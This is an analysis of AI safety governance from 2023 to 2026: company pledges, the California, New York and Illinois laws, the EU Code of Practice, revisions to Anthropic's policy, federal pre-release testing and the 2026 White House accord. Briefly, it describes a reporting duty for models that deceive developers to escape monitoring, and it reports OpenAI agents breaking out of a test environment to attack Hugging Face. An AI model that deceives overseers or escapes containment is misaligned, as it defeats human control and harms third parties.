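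The larger problem is that purchasing rules mainly protect the purchaser. An agency can require a chatbot to keep its records confidential, but the most serious risks that AI testers look for, such as help with biological weapons, come from what other people might do with a model, even if no agency buys it. To reduce those risks, the government would have to set conditions on how companies develop their models and sell them to everyone else, which goes well beyond what the 2017 order required. President Trump's June 2026 order on testing models before release addresses the wider danger to the public, but participation is voluntary.

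A state could create a safe harbour that gives AI developers a defence in court if they follow a recognised safety framework. This could reach companies that don't sell to the government, and the state could copy Ohio's rule that companies must keep up with revisions. Developers would value the defence only if they expected to lose lawsuits without it. Legislators would have to choose the framework carefully, because recognising a weak one would take away injured people's claims against companies that had done little to prevent the harm. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, looked at cybersecurity and privacy as models for AI in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, and recommended that the government make some safeguards compulsory, depending on the risk.

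## AI companies' safety pledges and the laws that followed

AI safety frameworks became compulsory much sooner than NIST's cybersecurity framework, which is still voluntary for most American companies. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and California has required the largest developers to have one since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own version of the requirement.

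Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have required every leading AI developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The states have largely achieved the first goal but not the second, which was stricter.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models internally and with outside experts, share information about risks, protect model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

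The September version dropped the cutoff at the industry frontier and applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it also covered new models from companies behind the frontier.

The companies intended to keep the pledges until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", as quoted in Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* also described them as designed to advance a legal regime. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. But James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media told Fortune (2023) that many technology companies had failed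 to keep voluntary pledges.

Congress has not passed a law of that kind, and the pledges outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. It is unclear whether a state law could end them. California's law covers roughly half of the pledges' eight subjects, including public reporting and the security of model weights, but not labelling AI-generated content or research on bias. Nobody has been given the job of deciding whether that coverage is "substantially the same". This matters little in practice, because nobody can enforce the pledges.

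The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 went further by agreeing to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Other companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

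A reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Critics had predicted that governments would respond to demands for a law by pointing to a pledge. But the department was announcing the agreements that day, so its answer is weak evidence of its later plans.

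### How far the companies kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if a company's own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

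OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points). The average was 53 percent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies earned no points.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company's actual conduct may be better or worse. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it, and some signatories develop few models whose weights need protecting. A company could also earn a point for a published policy that its staff ignored.

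The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything. The six companies that scored highest were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and they might have published much of the same material without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report publicly six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they had done differently because of it.

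The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a framework or not. Only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least four of the original sixteen had broken their promise.

A company can fail to follow its own safety framework. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The reasoning may be sound,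 but both changes loosened rules that the company had failed to meet.

### The bill that failed and the bill that passed

California legislators first tried to make such promises binding in 2024. They passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the state's current law. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

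Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it only required the largest developers to do the safety testing they had repeatedly promised to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had signed both the White House and Seoul pledges. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost without considering how people used them. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the companies' pledges made a law unnecessary. The defeat therefore counts against the supporters' prediction that companies would back laws built on their own pledges, or at least not oppose them. It is much weaker evidence that the pledges stopped the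 bill, since the legislature passed it despite them.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025). The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The company was offering a voluntary commitment in place of a legal duty. The legislature accepted only a small part of the idea. Under the final law, the state can let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead, only if that standard is roughly equivalent to California's or stricter.

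The law's opening findings, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), are the best evidence that AI pledges led to a law. Legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory. The companies' example had also shown legislators that such a duty was practical.

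### What legislators copied and what they added

California's law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions and much of the same wording. The table compares both laws with earlier company practice.

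| Subject | Company pledges and practice | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promised at Seoul | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | The same, from 2028 |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own |
| Report on each new model | Promised to the White House | Compulsory, but an existing system card can count | The same, with some summaries in machine-readable form |
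| Outside testing | Promised to the White House | Company must describe how far it used outside evaluators | The same |
| Serious incidents | General promise to share information | Report to the state within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Risks from a company's internal use of models | Not in the White House pledges | Summary to the state, normally every three months | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Left to each company | Ban on retaliation, and an anonymous channel at large developers | The same |
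| Yearly outside audit | Anthropic commissions a review of its procedures | None | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Refusal to release an unsafe model | Promised at Seoul | None | None |

The companies had therefore already done or promised most of what is in the first four rows. Legislators added duties to report to the state and protected employees who raise concerns. They left out the strongest Seoul promise, that a company would not deploy a model whose risks it could not control.

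Even the added duties are narrow. Under both states' incident-reporting rules, a developer must report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The rules are broader for AI deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A salesperson who overheard something alarming would have to rely on other employment laws. If a protected California employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

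Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but the main penalty clause in both laws applies only to large developers. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The public will see little of what companies report, because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries.

### New York and Illinois

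New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

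MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that amendments replaced much of the bill with text from California's law. Legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also gave the state's financial services regulator broad power to write rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without another vote in the legislature. However, the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

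Illinois legislators started from the California and New York laws and added an annual audit. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to Anintent (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators had amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and an organisation called Secure AI. The changes specified what an audit should include and how to protect companies' secrets, delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, and confirmed that private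 citizens could not sue under the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

When Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI regulation bill on July 6, 2026, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). He said he acted because there was no federal law, rather than because any pledge had succeeded or failed.

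The auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, and does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. As with outside certification of chemical plants, a company could pass while its products remained dangerous.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before any company published a safety framework, so the frameworks can't have led to the Act. But they did influence how it works in practice. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out how developers can meet these requirements, including by writing a safety framework.

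Developers don't have to sign the Code, but those that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Under that chapter, a developer must decide in advance which risks it will accept, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. This requirement is closer to the Seoul promise than anything in the California or Illinois laws. But the company still sets its own criteria, so a company willing to tolerate high risks can set lenient ones.

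| Law | Main threshold | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
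| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits due from 2028 |

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million, or 3 percent. A large company might see the American fines as a minor cost, though a lawsuit by a state attorney general could also damage its reputation.

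Illinois will also charge developers for the cost of administering its law. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but developers do not have to pass a safety test. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that New York had opened its own registration by November 2026.

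### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

While states were making safety frameworks compulsory, companies were changing the commitments in theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to state that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has revised its policy more often, weakening some parts and strengthening others, as its published versions show.

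The early revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, but it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger protections. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of protections, it narrowed that level's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded one.

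Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. It also dropped its unilateral promise to protect future models against theft by governments, and now recommends that protection for the whole industry. GovAI noted that Anthropic had also dropped a commitment that, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company would make a written case that the risks were acceptable.

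Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The new policy lists safety goals on which the company will publicly grade itself, though the company says these are not hard commitments.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to holding back a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it is clearly ahead of its rivals. If all its leading rivals can make such arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If even one leading rival is careless and keeps up, neither promise applies. Fauchet and others identified this weakness in voluntary regimes.

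Anthropic had changed the policy four more times by July 2026. It gave the trust that elects much of its board the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and it promised to disclose when it removes material from the public version. But it now guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance. It also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. A model does not cross the new threshold if overall AI progress stays steady, even if AI tools do much to sustain that progress.

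Anthropic (2026) gave two main reasons for the February rewrite besides the inconclusive tests that Karnofsky described: the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". When Anthropic wrote the original policy, it hoped that governments would be helping by the time such protections were needed.

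The pledge to pause therefore weakened partly because stronger regulation had not arrived. A demanding pledge may not last long without a law, although supporters of pledges usually ask whether a pledge will produce one. GovAI argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for strict regulation than it has. Karnofsky gave a somewhat different account, writing that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws.

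California's law was already in force when Anthropic made these changes, but it did not prevent them. A developer that materially changes its legally required framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so its more ambitious promises can be left out of the document that the state requires it to follow. It would still break the law if it made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. In Europe, Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so it still faces a condition on going ahead with risky models.

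### Whether the laws raise the standard

The laws raise the standard for companies that had done little. California now requires large developers, including any that ignored the Seoul deadline, to publish a framework, and it can fine those that break their own. Companies must also give the state information they were not previously obliged to share. By these measures, the pledges led to stronger rules within about two years.

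For the leading companies, the laws mostly make existing practice compulsory. Karnofsky had hoped that if the political will existed, governments would treat voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation. The states now require companies to have a framework, but they set no minimum for what it must achieve. Suppose one company strengthens its protections when a model gives novices a 1 percent chance of making a biological weapon, and another waits until the chance is 20 percent. Both could comply with California's law, as long as each published its threshold and followed its own rules.

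Penalties for breaking a framework could make frameworks vaguer. A company that promises to test every three months risks a fine if it is three days late, and it can avoid that risk by promising to test "regularly" instead. Canadian chemical companies hesitated to sign a one-page safety statement for a similar reason. Nobody has yet shown that California's law has had this effect, and regulators or auditors could counter it by publicly criticising vague promises.

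Campos predicted in 2023 that governments would adopt the companies' weak version of a safety framework over a stronger one. The record supports much of this. Stricter bills had a real chance of becoming law, since legislatures in two large states passed them, but one governor rejected the bill and the other insisted on weakening it. The pledges may have contributed to this outcome by giving the governors a milder model to accept. But the companies' opposition and the governors' own objections to the drafting could have produced the same result without any pledges.

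Once enacted, California's milder law did more than any pledge to weaken New York's. Hochul and the legislature could point to a working statute that made their own bill look like an outlier, and companies could ask for consistent rules. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from making separate rules in this area. If a weak AI regime becomes entrenched in the United States, the state statutes may therefore be a larger cause than the pledges that preceded them.

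The main evidence against entrenchment comes from Illinois. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 required annual audits, and the law he signed in 2025 did not. Illinois legislators passed the requirement in 2026 with almost no opposition. Campos had doubted that anyone would tighten a weak first version within five years, but Illinois strengthened verification within a year of California's law. No one in the United States has added a limit on acceptable risk.

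The audits also fit Karnofsky's revised view that laws follow what leading companies already do. Anthropic was already paying outsiders to review whether it followed its own procedures, and it supported the Illinois bill after negotiating the details. The companies that fought SB 1047 had faced the much less familiar prospect of a legal judgment that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

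Advocates do not appear to have lost interest after their partial win in California. Within months, Secure AI, apparently the group that sponsored SB 53, was negotiating over audits in Illinois. Hubinger expects small victories to build influence, while others fear that they drain a movement's energy. Secure AI's behaviour fits Hubinger's view better, though one group is a small sample.

State officials will also regularly review the rules. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. Illinois's emergency agency must report every year from 2029 and can recommend changes to any part of the law. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used similar reviews to tighten their limits, but they could make new cuts binding within months, while the legislatures in California and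 Illinois would have to pass another bill.

Illinois legislators also tried to protect the audits from a weaker federal standard. A developer can meet the state's requirements by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. That protection would fail if Congress preempted the state laws, as some federal bills under discussion in 2026 would do.

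## US government testing before release and the White House accord of 2026

State laws now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but they don't authorize government testing of models before release. Federal officials do this testing, and companies take part voluntarily. People who want a stronger federal regime mostly want Congress to make the testing compulsory, and some also want the government to be able to block a release. Congress had done neither by December 2026.

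### From Bletchley to five laboratories

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government hosted the first international AI safety summit. The United States and several other governments agreed there with leading companies to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Their statement created no legal duties and left the details of access for later.

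OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing body, later called CAISI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs only in May 2026, two and a half years after the Bletchley summit, and Meta still had not signed one.

CAISI had reported more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first companies signed. That count doesn't show how thorough the tests were, or whether any company changed or delayed a model because of its results. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models that anyone can download, so some of the tests may not have needed a company's permission.

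The testers can only advise. If they found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the company could release it the next day without warning anyone and still comply with the agreements.

### An order without a mandate

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration considered going much further. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Just Security noted that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) describes reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory.

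By late May the draft order was voluntary. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had invited AI executives to a signing, but Trump rejected the draft hours beforehand. BGR, a lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on June 2 cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30.

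The order, number 14409, gave agencies 60 days to build its classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers. Through the framework, developers can ask whether their model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

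The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to these partners, which may be weeks or months before its public release. For example, a company planning to share a model with banks on September 1 could give officials access from August 2. But the developer chooses when to share the model with partners, and the order doesn't require it to wait if officials need more time.

Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security considers it the most important clause in the order because it rejected the idea of an FDA for AI, and reports that the administration added it after the May draft. BGR's comparison of the two versions lists the shorter review window and a larger role for the commerce secretary among the notable differences, but not this clause. If the clause was new, opponents of a mandate won both it and a shorter review in those two weeks.

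The clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as a basis for licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president can revoke the clause. Another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

Officials probably found it easier to drop the mandatory scheme because they had a voluntary one to announce instead. Lyon criticised a similar habit in American climate policy. But the finished voluntary scheme can't have caused the decision, since officials seem to have dropped the mandate before they finished it. A president would also have struggled to impose licensing without a statute.

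Some in the industry worried that the voluntary system would later become mandatory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, wrote that these fears remained, and that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". In 2012 the US Chamber of Commerce predicted that voluntary cybersecurity standards would become mandatory, but for most businesses they did not.

### Ninety minutes' notice

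The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model came on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department's export-control office gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Anthropic also suspended its Fable 5 model. The government had never before used export controls to decide who could use an AI model.

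Mythos 5 became available again first to an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the government lifted the controls entirely on June 30. In the same weeks, OpenAI agreed to a government request, made without any public order, to limit its upcoming models to partners that officials had vetted.

OpenAI was not legally required to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks. Export controls could back AI testing in the way the nuclear regulator backs its industry's self-regulation. But the nuclear regulator works under published rules and a statute written for the purpose, while the government has not published the names of the trusted partners or the criteria for choosing them.

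Officials can also use a hidden threat against companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that giving officials a say over early access could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

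### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework on time, at the end of July, and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), they do not plan to publish it, and only participating companies will see the details. The June order requires secrecy for the hacking benchmark, but it does not require officials to keep the framework secret or to publish it.

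Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A group of officials from across the administration would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

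One reported term would go well beyond earlier commitments by requiring companies to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access to it in detail, and limit their own employees' use of it. Earlier schemes mostly ignored the danger from models that a company uses internally before release. That danger became real in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was partly involved.

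The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers would be unlikely to submit them voluntarily anyway. American open-weight developers are divided about being left out. They avoid the review, but customers may prefer products that appear to have government approval.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the selected companies had seen a preview, while officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable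 federal rules, objected to the secrecy because rules that only companies have read give nobody else any assurance.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text on September 1, arguing that it was probably unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

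The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. Two of the records are a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and a draft executive order from May 24. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories, dated from June 25 to September 17, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. Companies are evidently using that part of the scheme, but the list doesn't show how many models officials have reviewed or what they found. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

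Secrecy weakens the case that this testing will lead to a law. NIST's cybersecurity framework was public, so Ohio could name it in a statute and auditors could grade agencies against it. A state can't write standards into law if it hasn't seen them. Protect Democracy also complained to the court that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing the federal ones. Members of Congress could ask for a private briefing, but they would have trouble debating the terms in public.

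### What six companies signed

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

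Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reprints most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
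- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal and external checkers and oversees repairs.

The verbs in the accord vary a good deal in strength.

| Subject | Wording in the accord | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for safety | "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" | An opinion |
| The four layers | Companies "should" have them | A recommendation |
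| The same four layers, at the end | "each of our companies are committed to doing this" | A promise with no date |
| Meetings between companies | They "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" | A promise with no schedule |
| Future law | "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" | A possibility |

In the sentence near the end, the companies commit themselves to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them. That is stronger than the earlier "should", which on its own would promise almost nothing. But the companies don't say when they will start, and they face no stated consequence if they never do.

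The outside audit promised in the accord is also a limited check. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor. The accord sends the auditor's report to the company's own board, whereas Illinois will require large developers to publish theirs starting in 2028. None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model that fails.

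The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that the commitments go little further than frontier companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had recently said they would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The accord may require more of signatories that had no such arrangement.

The accord was a bigger change for the government. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, explained that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Trump had dismissed doomsday fears about AI as "a hoax". After September 29, legislators who wanted compulsory audits could point to his signature on a document that recommended audits and raised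 the possibility of a law.

The accord is a weaker step toward legislation, though, than the 2023 White House pledges, because it leaves open whether there should be any regulation, while the pledges treated regulation as the expected next step. The Illinois legislature had also acted before the companies made their joint pledge, making outside audits compulsory for large developers in July with the first law of its kind.

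### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

Eastland reported that the accord has no legal weight, but consumer law can sometimes give a voluntary promise a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include breaking a public promise that was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. The FTC has brought many such cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

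If a signatory never hired an outside evaluator, it could argue that the accord only recommended one. The FTC could quote in reply the companies' statement that they were "committed" to these steps. It could also point out that the accord presents the four layers as a reason for customers to have confidence in the technology, which suggests that the companies wanted the promise to influence buyers.

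Much of the rest would be hard to enforce. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything. Since the accord has no deadline, a company could say for years that it was still preparing. A company that hired a lenient evaluator would also have kept its word. The FTC's best case would be against a company that falsely told customers an auditor had approved its safeguards, but that claim would be deceptive even without the accord.

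For a first deception of this sort, the FTC can usually get an order to make the company stop, and can seek fines only if the company then breaks the order. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case. Trump said of the accord that "it really is a form of protection", and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. State attorneys general can bring similar claims under their own consumer laws, and states that have already passed an AI safety law may be more willing to bring them.

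### The request for a slower pace

In September, Amodei and other AI leaders had publicly called for slower development of the most advanced models, which the accord doesn't provide for. Amodei wanted companies to "pace the frontier" together. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, so he said the government would need to issue a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and the rate at which they improve.

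The Center for AI Safety suggested that the promise of regular meetings could be the most important part of the accord if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. A president's signature can't provide that waiver by itself. It may signal that federal enforcers will tolerate the meetings, but private parties can also sue, and only Congress can remove that right. Companies also run much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to release it.

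In the economic model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies make pledges to avoid regulation. With the 2026 accord, some companies were instead asking the government to let them coordinate more than the law clearly allowed, and they got an agreement to hold meetings. This doesn't mean they wanted regulation, because a company can want permission to coordinate with its rivals and still oppose a law that lets officials block its models.

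### What Congress did

On the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on government access to models before release. Bipartisan talks on a wider federal law had also stalled. The one-page accord is unlikely to be why senators blocked the bill, since they had probably formed their views before that day. The administration had opposed mandatory review since at least June, and that opposition may have led to both the accord and the blocking of the bill.

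Statements by legislators and officials are better evidence, but there are few of them. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. He treated the accord as something to build on. Sacks argued that existing laws would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage has occurred. Sacks's argument, if correct, would be a reason not to legislate whether or not there was an accord.

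Eastland wrote that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules" at a time of rising public concern. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. That gives the administration a plausible motive to forestall legislation, but it doesn't show that the accord had that effect. There is no clear public case of a legislator who supported a testing or audit bill and then dropped it because of the accord.

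Members of Congress kept introducing stronger bills. Six weeks later, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill for compulsory NSA reviews, which would turn the June scheme's voluntary review into a requirement. But bills are easy to introduce, and most never get a vote.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead require audits, preempt state laws and put oversight in a civilian federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She was objecting to national security officials' control of the June scheme. The bill was already public in early August, so the accord can't have inspired it, but the secrecy of the government's testing gave her an argument for it.

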